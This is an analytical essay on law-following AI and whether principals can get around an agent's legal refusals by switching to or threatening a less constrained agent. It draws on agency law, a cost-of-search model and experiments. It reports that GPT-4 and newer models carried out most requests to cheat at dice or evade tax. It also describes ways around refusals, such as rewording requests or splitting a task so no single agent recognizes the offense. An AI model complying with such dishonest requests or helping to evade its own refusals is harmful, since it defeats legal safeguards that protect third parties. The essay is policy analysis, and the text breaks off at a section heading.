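# Can a Principal Escape an Agent's Legal Constraints by Switching to a Less Constrained Agent?

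## The chauffeur who will not speed

Law-following AI is a proposal to build AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for people, so that they refuse to break the law even when those people want them to. Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, has been its chief advocate. One objection is that people whose agent refuses can get another. Rohin Shah, a machine-learning researcher who works on AI safety, raised this with O'Keefe in 2020, using the example of a chauffeur.

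In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Shah described a chauffeur who keeps to the posted speed limit in a country where the police tolerate driving up to 10 miles per hour above it. The employer fires the chauffeur and hires one who will go faster. Shah's comment was in a thread that Michael St. Jules opened on February 2, 2020, to ask whether designers could cap a very capable AI's chance of breaking the law, for instance by ruling out any action with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so. Because the analogy comes from a forum comment rather than a legal treatise or court case, its authority depends entirely on its reasoning.

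Before the chauffeur came up, Shah and O'Keefe had been arguing about whether the law should constrain the owners of AI systems or the systems themselves. Shah wanted to hold owners accountable for what their systems do. O'Keefe replied that the police would then need AI systems able to work out whether another AI's conduct was legal, and that if anyone could build those, society might as well put the same ability into the agents themselves. O'Keefe argued that this would avoid an arms race between AI systems that hide offenses and AI systems that look for them, and would give enforcers a better view of what an agent was doing. Shah agreed in part, writing that constraining the actor is the better method "if you can ensure it for all actors". But then someone also has to stop the principal from finding a different actor whom the law does not bind.

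Shah also doubted that anyone knew how to program an AI so that it was guaranteed to obey the law. The chauffeur example is worth taking seriously because it does not depend on that doubt. This chauffeur understands the speed limit and always obeys it, but the car still ends up speeding.

It also matters that the second chauffeur exceeds the speed limit by only 10 miles per hour. Say the posted limit is 60 and the enforced limit is 70. A 35-mile trip takes 35 minutes with the first chauffeur and 30 with the second, so the employer saves five minutes and still gets no ticket. Shah chose an offense that is minor and that the police tolerate, and both features make switching chauffeurs look easy. An employer who wanted a chauffeur to run somebody over would presumably have more trouble hiring one and much more to fear from the police. The objection has the same structure in both cases, but it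 may not be equally strong.

The objection depends on coverage, the share of the agents available to a principal that refuse a given unlawful act. Shah's condition holds only when coverage is complete. Otherwise, the principal can choose an agent that does not refuse. Can compliance built into agents then secure lawful conduct by itself, or does it work only when the law also applies to the principals who choose them?

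### Principals, agents and who answers for the act

Lawyers and economists call the employer in this story a principal and the chauffeur an agent. A principal is the person or body an agent acts for, and can choose or replace that agent. The standard American summary of the common law of agency is the *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. Under section 1.01, an agency relationship arises when the principal and the agent both agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control.

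A chauffeur fits this definition easily, but an AI system fits it badly, because section 3.05 provides for "any person" to serve as an agent, and it is doubtful that software can consent in the legal sense. Writers on AI still use the vocabulary of agency law because it describes the situation well, with someone giving instructions and something else acting on them.

The employer's power to fire the chauffeur is part of the legal relationship. Under Section 3.10, a principal can revoke an agent's authority by telling the agent so, whatever the two had agreed, except for certain powers that serve as security or that the parties have made irrevocable. The agent can give up the authority in the same way. Switching here means using the power to revoke to replace an agent that refuses an unlawful act with one that will do it. The replacement counts as less constrained if it is willing to do some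 unlawful things that its predecessor refused, even if it refuses others.

Agency law protects the chauffeur's refusal up to a point. An agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit, but section 8.09 limits the duty of obedience to "all lawful instructions", so the chauffeur has no duty to speed when ordered to. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) notes two further rules that support this one. A court will not enforce an agent's promise to commit an unlawful act, and an agent who commits one on orders is still personally liable for it. However, section 8.09 does not require the employer to keep a chauffeur who refuses.

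Suppose the second chauffeur, speeding on the employer's instructions, hits a cyclist. The cyclist can sue the chauffeur, and can also sue the employer because section 2.04 makes employers liable for torts (roughly, civil wrongs such as careless injury) that employees commit within the scope of their work. An employee, for this purpose, is an agent whose principal has the right to control how the work is done. The order to speed affects whether the employer can then recover the damages from the chauffeur. Saylor Academy's account of agents' liability explains that an agent who did wrong without authority must reimburse the principal. This chauffeur would not have to, because the employer directed the speeding.

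In the human case, the law can constrain the employer in two ways. An agent-side constraint is a legal limit that works through the agent, because the agent refuses to break the law. Principal-side liability consists of the legal consequences that fall on the principal for what the agent does. Firing the first chauffeur removes that chauffeur's refusal, but the employer remains liable for what any later chauffeur does. On Shah's road, neither has much effect between 60 and 70, since the police ignore everyone in that range, though the employer's liability would matter again after a crash.

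In AI research, an intent-aligned AI is one that reliably tries to do what its principal intends, lawful or not. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee this, and O'Keefe and colleagues stress that an AI without intent alignment may break the law even when its principal sincerely wants it to comply. The chauffeur example concerns a different problem, since Shah assumed throughout the thread that researchers had solved intent alignment. An intent-aligned AI still takes on whatever attitude to the law its principal has. If the principal wants to arrive on time and does not care about the speed limit, the AI will speed if necessary.

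### What law-following AI would require

O'Keefe wrote the 2025 article, published in the *Fordham Law Review*, with Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter. They consider agents more capable and dependable than those of early 2025, able to do anything a human expert can do at a computer. They argue that the law should place a broad set of legal duties on AI agents themselves and require the people responsible for these agents to design them to fulfill those duties rigorously. The agents would stay loyal to their principals within those limits. To follow the law, the agents would read statutes and cases in ordinary language, reason about how these apply, and ask a human lawyer when a case is hard. Many earlier scholars had instead pictured agents working from a short list of forbidden acts that programmers had translated into code.

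An AI agent cannot, strictly speaking, break the law today, because the law imposes duties on persons and AI agents are not persons. In *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, O'Keefe (2025) repeats a comparison from an earlier piece with Ramakrishnan, that telling AI systems to follow the law is at present a bit like telling cows to follow it. O'Keefe would prefer to give AI agents real duties without giving them any rights. A simpler approach would be to call an AI's act illegal whenever the same act would be illegal for a human, but O'Keefe thinks this would work badly as agents become less like people. An agent may soon copy itself and delegate work to the copies, deal with hundreds of people at once, or erase its own memory, and a jury would struggle to imagine a human doing the same.

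The principal's liability can also depend on whether the law places duties on the agent. An employer is liable for an employee's tort only if the employee has committed one. If an AI agent has no duties, it commits no torts, so its owner can't be liable in this way. O'Keefe concedes that courts could get around this by pretending, for the purpose of the owner's liability, that the agent was human.

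O'Keefe and colleagues care most that AI agents obey core criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law. They do not insist on perfect obedience to every law. They accept that an agent might sometimes run a legal risk, and they consider jaywalking far less important than murder. They think the case is strongest where AI agents exercise government power, and they are unsure when a requirement would be justified elsewhere. A chauffeur driving at 65 in a 60 zone would therefore concern them very little. Shah's objection seriously damages the proposal only if it also holds for serious crimes.

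They contrast law-following agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their principals and have no law-following constraint of their own. A henchman may still obey the law much of the time, because lawbreaking can get its principal into trouble. In their example, a drug smuggler scrupulously obeys traffic rules because saving a few minutes isn't worth a police search of the car. But a henchman breaks the law when doing so serves its principal's interests on balance, so on Shah's road it would presumably drive at 69.

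The henchman resembles the "bad man" described in 1897 by Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr., later a justice of the US Supreme Court. Holmes wrote that anyone who wants to know what the law is should look at it as a bad man does, who cares only about the material consequences it lets him predict. O'Keefe and colleagues contrast this attitude with what the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart called the internal point of view, in which a person accepts a rule as a guide to conduct rather than merely as a warning about penalties. They want AI agents to behave as though they held that view, whether or not a machine can hold any view. They also note that, on one reading of Holmes, comparing henchmen to the bad man is too kind to them. The legal scholar David Luban distinguishes the bad man from a "very bad man", who breaks a contract, refuses to pay the fine and then obstructs attempts to collect it, and an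 AI henchman that hides its lawbreaking is closer to the very bad man.

In these terms, the bad man in Shah's example is the employer. The first chauffeur has something like Hart's attitude. The employer sees that nothing happens to people who exceed the speed limit, and so hires a chauffeur who will. Law-following AI would change the agent's attitude but not the principal's. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that bad people are a fact of life but bad AI agents are not, because people design AI agents and can decline to deploy the bad ones. That is true of people collectively, but it helps little if each principal decides separately and some want a bad agent.

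To their credit, they acknowledge this problem, in terms close to Shah's. They write that a law-following constraint is, from the principal's perspective, "a tax on the principal's goals". They expect that most people would be horrified to learn that their agent had seriously harmed someone for their benefit, but that many would not mind if it cut a few legal corners. If henchmen are on the market and no significant legal mechanism discourages their use, some people will choose them, and developers will have less reason to build anything else.

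O'Keefe and colleagues disagree with Shah about what to conclude. They use "law-following AI" to name both a kind of agent and a policy of requiring that kind of agent, and the chauffeur objection applies very differently to the two. The objection looks very strong against a developer who builds a law-abiding agent and simply hopes that customers will use it. A legal requirement, however, is meant to bring about Shah's own condition by making every available agent refuse. O'Keefe and colleagues consider placing such duties on those who develop, possess, deploy or use AI agents. The dispute is then over whether any such requirement could cover enough agents, and their uncertainty about the private sector weakens their case here, because a mandate that covers only the government leaves everyone else free to switch to a less constrained agent.

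They say they do not disagree with scholars who want to make principals liable for their agents' wrongs. They offer law-following design as a complement to liability, especially where liability is a weak safeguard. Their main example is government, since legal immunities often shield officials and the state from lawsuits.

This complicates one of the benefits they claim, which is that if AI agents reliably obey the law, the state can spend less on policing them and intrude less on their principals' privacy. That seems right if all agents comply, but if only some do, it could backfire, because a state that relaxes its enforcement in response also makes it safer to use the agents that don't. This would widen the gap between the law as written and as enforced, which in Shah's example was the reason for firing the chauffeur.

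### How far the comparison with a human chauffeur holds

Shah's chauffeur is human, and a human driver has reasons to obey the law that no AI agent shares. A driver who speeds on orders may have to pay the fine or damages personally, and in a bad enough case may go to prison. A principal who fires a chauffeur for refusing to speed can hire one with fewer scruples, but the replacement will still fear these penalties, so some of the agent-side constraint remains.

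O'Keefe and colleagues count fear of personal liability among the most powerful checks on human lawbreaking, and an AI henchman lacks it. When a principal replaces one AI agent with another, neither fears punishment. The first agent's resistance came entirely from how its developer built it, so a second agent that another developer built differently may not resist at all. The missing fear of liability is also why O'Keefe was unwilling to rely on the owner's liability alone. Cullen O'Keefe (2022) observed in *Law-Following AI 4* that a human employee is usually liable alongside the employer, so a regime that makes only the owner of an AI liable constrains the AI less than a person doing the same work. A human driver facing charges might also testify against the employer in return for a lighter sentence, but an AI faces no sentence and so has no such reason to turn on its principal.

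A human chauffeur who refuses to speed may lose their salary, and some will speed to keep the job. An AI agent has no salary to lose, so the threat of replacement should not weaken its refusal in the same way, unless training has given it a goal that replacement would keep it from achieving. A well-built law-following agent might therefore be harder to pressure than a person. It might also be easier to bypass, because the principal can give the order to a different agent.

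## When switching pays

Whether a principal gives the order to a different agent depends on what the principal would gain and lose by switching. Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) applies the standard economic analysis of choice to crime. It assumes that a person commits an offense if the utility they expect from it exceeds what they could get by spending their time and resources on something else. On this view, some people become criminals because they have more to gain or less to lose than others, even though their basic motives are the same. Becker's offender acts in person, but a principal who wants an unlawful act from an agent must first find a willing one, so the calculation must also include the effort and expense of the search.

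### A model of the decision

The model below is an illustration in Becker's tradition, and its dollar figures are made up. In it, a principal's agent refuses to commit some unlawful act. The violation would be worth b to the principal over a year. The expected sanction on the principal, e, is the chance of a penalty times its size, summed over the year. A principal who already had a willing agent would go ahead whenever b is larger than e.

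Replacing the agent adds two costs. One is k, the fixed cost of the change, which includes any loss because the newcomer is worse at the job. The other is the cost of finding a newcomer who will do it. Suppose each candidate costs t to try. If coverage is c, a candidate picked at random is willing with probability 1 − c, so the principal will on average try 1/(1 − c) candidates before one agrees. At 80% coverage that means five candidates, at 95% twenty, and at 99% a hundred. The expected cost of the search is t/(1 − c), and switching pays for itself within the first year when

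b − e > k + t/(1 − c).

The principal can use the same condition to decide whether to keep looking. Another interview costs t and has a 1 − c chance of producing a gain of b − e − k. If the first interview was worth holding, so is the twentieth, however much the first nineteen cost. This assumes that the principal knows c. A principal who expected 80% coverage but has met nineteen refusals in a row should suspect that coverage is higher, and may reasonably stop looking.

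In the case of Shah's chauffeur, suppose the route is 30 miles, the car covers it 400 times a year, and the employer values an hour at $100. The trip takes 30 minutes at 60 miles per hour and about 25.7 minutes at 70. Driving at 70 would save the employer 28.6 hours a year, so b is about $2,857. The police mostly ignore a car doing 70, but each trip carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $300 fine, which the employer pays, so e is $12 a year. Assume one chauffeur is as good as another, so k is zero.

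If it costs $150 to interview and test each candidate, switching pays until coverage reaches about 94.7%. At that point, the employer would be willing to interview about 19 people to save four minutes a trip. Testing software might cost $1, in which case switching pays until coverage reaches about 99.96%, where roughly one agent in 2,800 is still willing.

| Case | k | t | Switching pays until coverage reaches |
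|---|---|---|---|
| Human chauffeurs | $0 | $150 | 94.7% |
| Human chauffeurs, costly to replace | $2,000 | $150 | 82.3% |
| Human chauffeurs, counting five years of benefits | $0 | $150 | 98.9% |
| AI agents | $0 | $1 | 99.96% |
| AI agents, costly to replace | $2,000 | $1 | 99.88% |
| Either kind, with e at $3,000 | any | any | never pays |

Coverage deters switching only by raising the cost of finding a willing agent, so it has little effect when candidates are cheap to check. At $1 per candidate, raising coverage from zero to 99% adds just $99 to that cost. A high switching cost, k, can be a stronger deterrent. If moving to a new AI agent cost $3,000, say because the old one had learned the employer's habits, switching would not pay in the first year at any level of coverage. But the employer pays k once and collects the benefit, b, every year, so this protection wears off if the violation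 continues.

Raising e works at any level of coverage. If the employer faced a 1% chance per trip of a $750 fine, e would be $3,000, which is more than b, and a willing chauffeur would not be worth having even for free. If the fine stayed at $300, the police would need to catch about one trip in 42 for the same result. Lawmakers can also raise e by making principals liable for more of what their agents do.

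The conclusion that switching never pays at $3,000 assumes that the employer cares only about averages. The expected loss is only $143 a year, so an employer who likes risk might still switch. Becker showed that such people respond more to a change in the chance of punishment than to an equal percentage change in its size, and cited two studies of seven felonies in the United States that usually found this pattern. An employer who feels bad about speeding might not switch even at $12. The model can represent this with a smaller b, since Becker counted psychic as well as monetary income among the offender's gains.

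When the crime is serious, e is far larger and t rises too, because a candidate who refuses may call the police. Suppose an employer asks chauffeurs to run somebody over. If coverage is 99% and one refuser in a hundred reports the request, the employer has only about an even chance of finding a willing driver before meeting one who informs. The risk of being reported strongly protects against hiring people for serious crimes, but this protection may not carry over to software. Unless developers build AI agents to report such requests, t is as low for an agent that refuses to help with a murder as for one that refuses to speed.

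### How many suppliers have to refuse

The search formula holds only if the principal can always find another candidate to try. In a market with few suppliers, there may be no willing agent. Here c is the chance that any one supplier's agent refuses the act. If n suppliers are independent of one another, the chance that all of them refuse is c^n, and the chance that at least one is willing is 1 − c^n. With c at 0.95, that chance is 23% for 5 suppliers and 92% for 50. Lowering it to 10% with 50 suppliers would require each to refuse with a probability of about 99.8%. As a market grows, each supplier has to become stricter to keep the overall protection the same.

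Fifty chauffeurs each decide separately whether to accept a job, but 50 companies that resell the same AI model under different names offer what is nearly a single agent. If the model refuses a request through one company, it will probably refuse it through the others, so the chance of finding a willing agent is closer to 5% than to 92%. If the 50 companies build on five unrelated models, the chance is about 23%. Copies of a model can still behave differently, because its answers vary somewhat from run to run and each company can give it different instructions. But when working out n, it makes more sense to count separately built models than brand names.

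Separately built models may not be independent either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three companies, on 568 yes-or-no questions. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The paper suggests this is because the companies train on much of the same public internet, fine-tune with similar human feedback and use similar architectures. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which models built from the same components were more likely to have correlated outputs.

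It's hard to say how well the figure for forecasting errors applies to refusals. A developer can choose what its model refuses but not what forecasting errors the model makes, so refusals could differ much more between companies than errors do. The size of such correlations is also disputed. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) found that estimates of excess agreement between models can virtually disappear, depending on what the analyst assumes independence looks like and which models and questions the comparison includes.

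Correlation makes it more likely that every agent refuses a given act, but also more likely that every agent agrees to it, so it does not straightforwardly help the law. If all 50 suppliers use one model that refuses 95% of unlawful requests, every supplier carries out the other 5%, and no principal needs to switch. Mistaken refusals can also be shared. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes research by Bommasani and colleagues on how systems with shared components come to exclude the same individuals. If one agent wrongly refuses a principal's lawful request, all the others might refuse it too.

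### Ways around a refusal

A principal often gives up less by switching agents for a single task than by replacing the agent outright, as we have assumed so far. Suppose a company's AI bookkeeper refuses to backdate an invoice. The company can keep the bookkeeper for everything else and ask a second agent to produce that one invoice. This cuts k to almost nothing, because the company loses no quality on the rest of its accounts. It may also lower coverage, because the second agent sees only a request for a document dated March 3 and may have no way of knowing that the work was done in April. An agent can refuse only what it recognizes as unlawful, so c here is the share of agents that would refuse the isolated request, which may be much lower than the share that would refuse the whole fraud. Shah's employer can't gain much by switching this way, because any driver who can see the speedometer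 and the road signs can recognize the offense.

The owner of the company could also type in the new date personally. No agent then has to agree, so coverage no longer affects the calculation, and the owner faces the choice that Becker described. That choice depends on how long the step takes and how much more exposed the owner is after doing it personally. Changing a date takes seconds, but the employer in Shah's example would have to drive about 171 hours a year to save fewer than 29 hours of travel, and would get any speeding tickets as the driver.

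Even if legal constraints covered every agent and every agent refused, principals could commit offenses themselves, as people without agents must. The refusals would still prevent a lot of wrongdoing, because many large wrongs take thousands of hours of skilled work that no single person could do alone.

Often the principal does not need to switch. A customer who could profitably leave can threaten to do so and ask the supplier for a looser agent. The threat takes almost no effort to make, and the supplier has reason to believe it whenever b − e exceeds k + t/(1 − c). If the supplier gives in, nobody switches, so counting only departing customers would badly underestimate the problem. The supplier might loosen the agent for that customer alone. If it loosens the default instead, it also lowers coverage for every other principal in the market.

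### What suppliers offer when customers can leave

Garages that test car emissions have been under this sort of pressure for decades. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million tests at more than 11,000 private facilities in New York State. The garages could not freely compete on the price of a test, but they could keep an owner's repair business, by the paper's estimate worth thousands of dollars a year, by passing a car that should fail. An owner whose car failed could take it to another garage for the retest.

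Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and they were more likely to lose the customers they failed. Each additional competitor, up to the sixth, increased leniency, but by less than the one before. Bennett and colleagues consider it very unlikely that differences in cars from place to place explain the result. They also found that competition produced more leniency for the cars whose results were easiest to manipulate, which would be hard to explain if the garages were testing honestly.

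Two of their findings fit the model well. Garages whose customers were less likely to leave responded less to competition, as one would expect where k is high. New garages, which had few customers and poor odds of survival, were more lenient than established ones when they faced competition, so they led the decline in standards. In the model, each supplier that loosens its agent lowers c. This makes the search easier for every principal, so more customers of the suppliers that stay strict could profitably leave.

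The market for AI agents may be less vulnerable than this. A new AI company can win customers by charging less or building a better product, so it has less need to compete on leniency. Car owners also want only a pass from an emissions test, whereas most people want an AI agent mainly for lawful work. A supplier known for agents that break the law might lose more customers than it gained, but that depends on the offense. Few customers would leave a car service because its drivers do 65 in a 60 zone, and some may want their driver to speed. Bennett and colleagues give the example of passengers who tell a taxi driver to speed to the airport, knowing that it is illegal.

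### Written law and enforced law

Shah's employer gains from switching only because the police enforce a higher limit than the written one. If the legislature raised the written limit to 70, the first chauffeur would drive at 70 and b would fall to zero. If the police enforced 60, e would rise until it exceeded b. As long as the two limits differ, a principal gains more from replacing an agent that follows the written rule more closely.

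Custers (2023) observes in *The right to break the law* that every legal system has a gap like this, if only because there is no police officer on every street corner. Speeding and jaywalking are the typical examples. Some gaps are deliberate. O'Keefe and colleagues quote the legal scholar Kent Greenawalt, who pointed out that officials adopt simple rules that neither the drafters nor the enforcers expect to apply in full. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) likewise argue in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* that lawmakers have assumed leniency and discretion without writing them down.

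An experiment by members of the same group shows how much the unwritten leniency reduces enforcement. According to *Strict-ish liability*, a post on an Oxford ethics blog, the researchers recorded a car's speed over an hour-long commute and asked 52 programmers to write software that would issue speeding tickets. The programmers worked separately with the same data, and their programs ranged from issuing no tickets to issuing one for every sensor reading above the limit. Hartzog and colleagues say the total could exceed 500 tickets, on a route where there were never more than two police cars. The car also went slightly over the limit on hills when the driver had set the cruise control to exactly the limit.

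An agent that may never speed would have to aim lower to be safe on the hills, say at 57, and its employer would lose another 10.5 hours a year, worth about $1,053. This raises the gain from switching to an agent that drives at 70 from $2,857 to about $3,910. Excessive caution therefore gives even principals who never wanted to break the law a reason to look for less constrained agents, which may be willing to do other things those principals never asked about.

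Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) compares agents that always comply to police who catch everyone, and notes that people often chafe at perfect enforcement even of laws they approve of. In its two examples, AI cameras in Devon and Cornwall, England, caught 590 people without seatbelts, and Zurich scrapped a speed camera that had issued millions in fines. Custers mentions a ban on traffic cameras that the Iowa Senate approved in 2018, whose supporters thought drivers should have a "sporting chance" of getting away with violations. These are anecdotes, and none involves replacing an agent, but they suggest that the desire for some leeway is widespread and extends well beyond people who would call themselves lawbreakers.

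Hartzog and colleagues expect people to respond to overzealous automation with countermeasures. German activists, for example, made a game of destroying surveillance cameras, in which teams earned points. Hartzog and colleagues also think people will resist a faceless machine more readily than a police officer. Switching agents is a much milder countermeasure than smashing a camera. It may well be legal, and with software it takes a few minutes.

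An agent's refusal differs from perfect enforcement in that the principal can't challenge it in court, which makes switching more likely. A driver who gets a ticket from a speed camera can contest it. Custers gives the example of a man caught speeding after his wife's waters broke, whose fine a court can cancel. When an agent refuses to speed, there is no fine to contest, so a principal who thinks the agent has misread the law can only argue with it or find another. Some of these disputes would disappear if agents knew the law better. Hartzog and colleagues point out that many offenses allow a defense of necessity, which might cover speeding to get someone to a hospital. A chauffeur who refuses to speed in that situation may be enforcing the limit where the law allows an exception.

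### How strictly an agent should obey

If strict obedience to minor rules drives principals away, one response is to build agents that are less strict about them. Advocates of law-following AI are open to this. O'Keefe and colleagues do not insist on perfect obedience, and Lawfare's proceedings suggest that "perfectly" is probably the wrong standard for many laws. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) argues that absolute compliance by AI systems may become feasible but still be undesirable.

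In the model, a little leniency greatly reduces the gain from switching. If the first chauffeur is willing to drive at 65, replacing this chauffeur with one who drives at 70 gains the principal only about $1,319 a year. If e stays at $12 and candidates cost $150 each, switching then pays only until coverage reaches 88.5%, compared with 94.7% before. If the first chauffeur will drive at 70, the principal gains nothing by switching. For offenses that the police tolerate, such leniency may well be the cheapest way to keep principals from switching.

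Identifying those offenses is harder. An agent that broke any law whose expected penalty was smaller than the benefit would be an AI henchman. The agent would need to distinguish offenses that officials choose to ignore from offenses they fail to notice. One possible test is whether an official who saw the offense would act. A police officer who watches a car go by at 65 does nothing, but a tax inspector who watched someone falsify a return would certainly act, however rarely inspectors catch anyone. This test works in clear cases, but officials seldom announce what they tolerate, so an agent would often have to guess.

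Custers would probably object to letting agents guess. He wants imperfect enforcement, but he denies that citizens have any right to break the law, and thinks rules would be pointless if people could choose which to follow. He thinks discretion belongs to police officers, prosecutors and judges, and that society should decide which rules demand unconditional compliance. That would suit law-following AI quite well, since a legislature could publish a list of those rules and developers could build agents to match it. But publishing a tolerance of 10 miles per hour would in effect raise a limit of 60 to 70.

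Officials may also withdraw their leniency if too many agents rely on it. Hartzog and colleagues note that automated systems react to the same input in the same way. When the police tolerate 70, some human drivers do 70 and many stay closer to 60. If millions of AI drivers all treat 70 as acceptable, every car will do 70, and the police may decide that tolerating it has become dangerous.

Governments could instead close the gap by using AI to enforce the written law. If the police fined every trip above 60, e in the chauffeur example would be $120,000 a year and nobody would switch. But *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that if AI enforcers discovered and penalized even the most minor infractions, they could stamp out civil disobedience, obstruct legal reform and hand great power to whoever controls them. Custers also worries about reform, because he thinks legal systems need some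 lax enforcement to discover which rules are outdated. Many Western countries, for example, stopped enforcing their blasphemy laws in the 1970s and 1980s and later repealed them. For speeding, at least, full enforcement seems unnecessary, since catching one trip in 42 would make switching unprofitable.

The flexibility that switching provides is a poor argument for leaving less constrained agents on the market. If other agents obeyed every law to the letter, switching might keep the legal system from becoming too rigid to work. But Custers values deviation from the law because courts and legislators can see it and learn from it, and they learn nothing when a principal quietly changes agents. The flexibility would also go to whoever stands to profit most from breaking the law, whether or not the law is bad.

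Leniency about minor rules doesn't help with serious crimes either, since no police force tolerates them, though they are sometimes hard to detect. Suppose a fraud is worth $1 million to a company and carries a 1% chance of a $10 million penalty. The expected sanction is $100,000, so the company expects to gain $900,000. Even if each candidate costs $1,000 to try, the company profits from looking for a willing agent until coverage reaches about 99.9%.

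## Evidence from human agents who can be replaced

The model assumes that principals will look for an agent who does what they want. Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), in *Self-Interest through Delegation*, put people in a position close to that of Shah's employer. In three laboratory experiments, some principals repeatedly decided how much money to share with a recipient. Others hired agents to decide for them, and could hire a different agent the next time. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing.

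Hamman and colleagues propose that principals delegate partly to avoid taking direct responsibility for selfish or unethical behavior. Dividing a sum of money takes no skill, so the usual economic assumption, that people hire agents because the agents are better at the job, can't explain much here. A principal who hires an agent has only picked an agent, and doesn't have to face having personally kept nearly everything. The principal may never need to ask for a selfish division, because an agent who gives away too much can lose the job to one who gives away less. Shah's employer could do the same by keeping whichever chauffeur gets to the office soonest, without mentioning the speed limit.

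This suggests a correction to the model. In the model, b, the yearly value of the violation, is smaller for an employer who feels bad about speeding. If paying somebody else to speed relieves that feeling, then b is larger when the same employer has a willing agent. Having an agent might then lead some people to behave badly who otherwise wouldn't.

However, keeping the money was legal, so an agent who shared generously was not refusing to break the law. The experiments support the claim that principals who can choose their agents end up with agents who serve their interests, but they do not show how many of those agents would act unlawfully.

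The power to replace an agent can also improve the agent's behavior. In *An Experimental Investigation of Electoral Delegation and the Provision of Public Goods*, Hamman, Weber and Woon had groups elect a leader to decide how much each member would contribute to a public good. Everyone benefited from the good, but each member would rather have let the others pay for it. The groups elected cooperative leaders, replaced those who did not bring about full contributions, and fully funded the good. In some cases, though, a bare majority exploited everyone else's contributions. The voters gained from a cooperative leader, whereas the recipients in the sharing experiments lost from a selfish agent they had no part in hiring. Pedestrians on Shah's road are in the recipients' position, since they bear the risk of a fast driver and don't employ the chauffeur.

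### Asking people and machines to cheat

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) compared human agents with machines. In the main task, a dice game, participants saw ten rolls and reported each one, earning one cent for reporting a 1, two cents for a 2 and so on. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents, while one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

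The researchers randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to have a machine report them. Each person with a machine had one of three ways to instruct it: writing a rule for each number, choosing a set of example reports for it to learn from, or setting a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
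|---|---|
| Personally | 95% |
| By writing rules for a machine | about 75% |
| By choosing examples for a machine | about 50% |
| By setting a machine's goal on a dial | about 15% |

A second experiment let 596 people choose whether to use the machine or report the rolls themselves. About half used the machine, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern.

The machines in these two experiments were simple programs that never refused, so the differences came entirely from the principals. Köbis and colleagues think vaguer instructions make cheating feel less bad. Someone who turns a dial toward profit can leave the details to the machine, without spelling out the lie as they would by telling it to report every 3 as a 6. The 15% probably exaggerates the effect a little, because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, but the main findings held when the researchers looked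 at the reported numbers instead. Shah's employer can give a similarly vague instruction by telling the chauffeur to get there as fast as possible.

Only about 5% of people cheated when they had to report the rolls themselves. If every agent refuses, a principal can still commit the offense alone, as the owner of the company with the backdated invoice could, but many people apparently wouldn't do so for small dishonesties.

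Researchers asked 390 principals to write instructions in ordinary language, once for a human agent and once for a chatbot. By the principals' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and they did not ask for significantly more of it from the chatbot. The researchers gave the instructions to 975 people, who earned more if they followed them, and to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research, reports that people carried out 42% of the requests to cheat as much as possible and GPT-4 carried out 93%. The gap remained when people received the instructions written for the machine and the machine received those written for people, so the wording of the requests doesn't explain it.

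In another game, which was closer to lawbreaking, participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their income and paid 35% of the declared amount to the Red Cross as a tax. This time principals did ask machines to cheat slightly more than human agents. On average, they wanted machines to declare 82.9% of the income and human agents to declare 85.0%. When the principal wanted to declare nothing, human agents complied 26% of the time and GPT-4 complied 61% of the time.

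Köbis and colleagues found that people and GPT-4 each declared the whole income in 35% of these cases, but people declared part of it 39% of the time and GPT-4 only 4%. A principal who wanted to evade some tax, and did not much care how much, would therefore have gained little by switching from a human agent to GPT-4, whose advantage was that it more often declared none of the income.

For complete evasion, coverage was 74% among the human agents and 39% for GPT-4. By the search formula, a principal would have to try an average of about 3.8 people to find one who would declare nothing, but only about 1.6 machines. For the dice game, the averages are 2.4 people and 1.1 machines. The comparison is a little unfair to the human agents, because the machine figures describe how one model responded to many differently worded requests. If GPT-4 refused, a principal would probably do better to reword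 the request than to try another copy.

The researchers repeated the dice game with OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.3. Llama carried out 79% of the requests for full cheating and the other models 98%. The researchers then tested six reminders about honesty, which differed in wording and position. The most effective one came at the end of the principal's message and forbade the model to misreport die rolls under any circumstances. GPT-4 usually became honest with any of the six, but the three newer models still cheated in most cases under the five less effective reminders. A ban that has to name the task isn't very practical, because the supplier must foresee each offense, and a principal who wants to cheat won't add the ban. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so these rates are a poor guide to the agents that companies sell today.

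In a supplementary experiment by Köbis and colleagues, principals gave no instructions. They chose an agent after seeing how each candidate had reported die rolls in the past. Principals preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. This is the closest the team's research comes to switching, and it shows an easy way to do it. A principal who can see each candidate's record doesn't have to test them one by one, and no candidate can report an improper request because the principal never makes one.

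The stakes in these games were tiny. Cheating at dice could earn a participant at most 25 cents, there was no fine for it, and a human agent who refused gave up only a small bonus. A real accountant who hides a client's income could lose their license or go to prison, which should make refusals more common than they were in the tax game. But an accountant who depends on that client for a living may be less willing to refuse.

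### When a gatekeeper can stop a wrong

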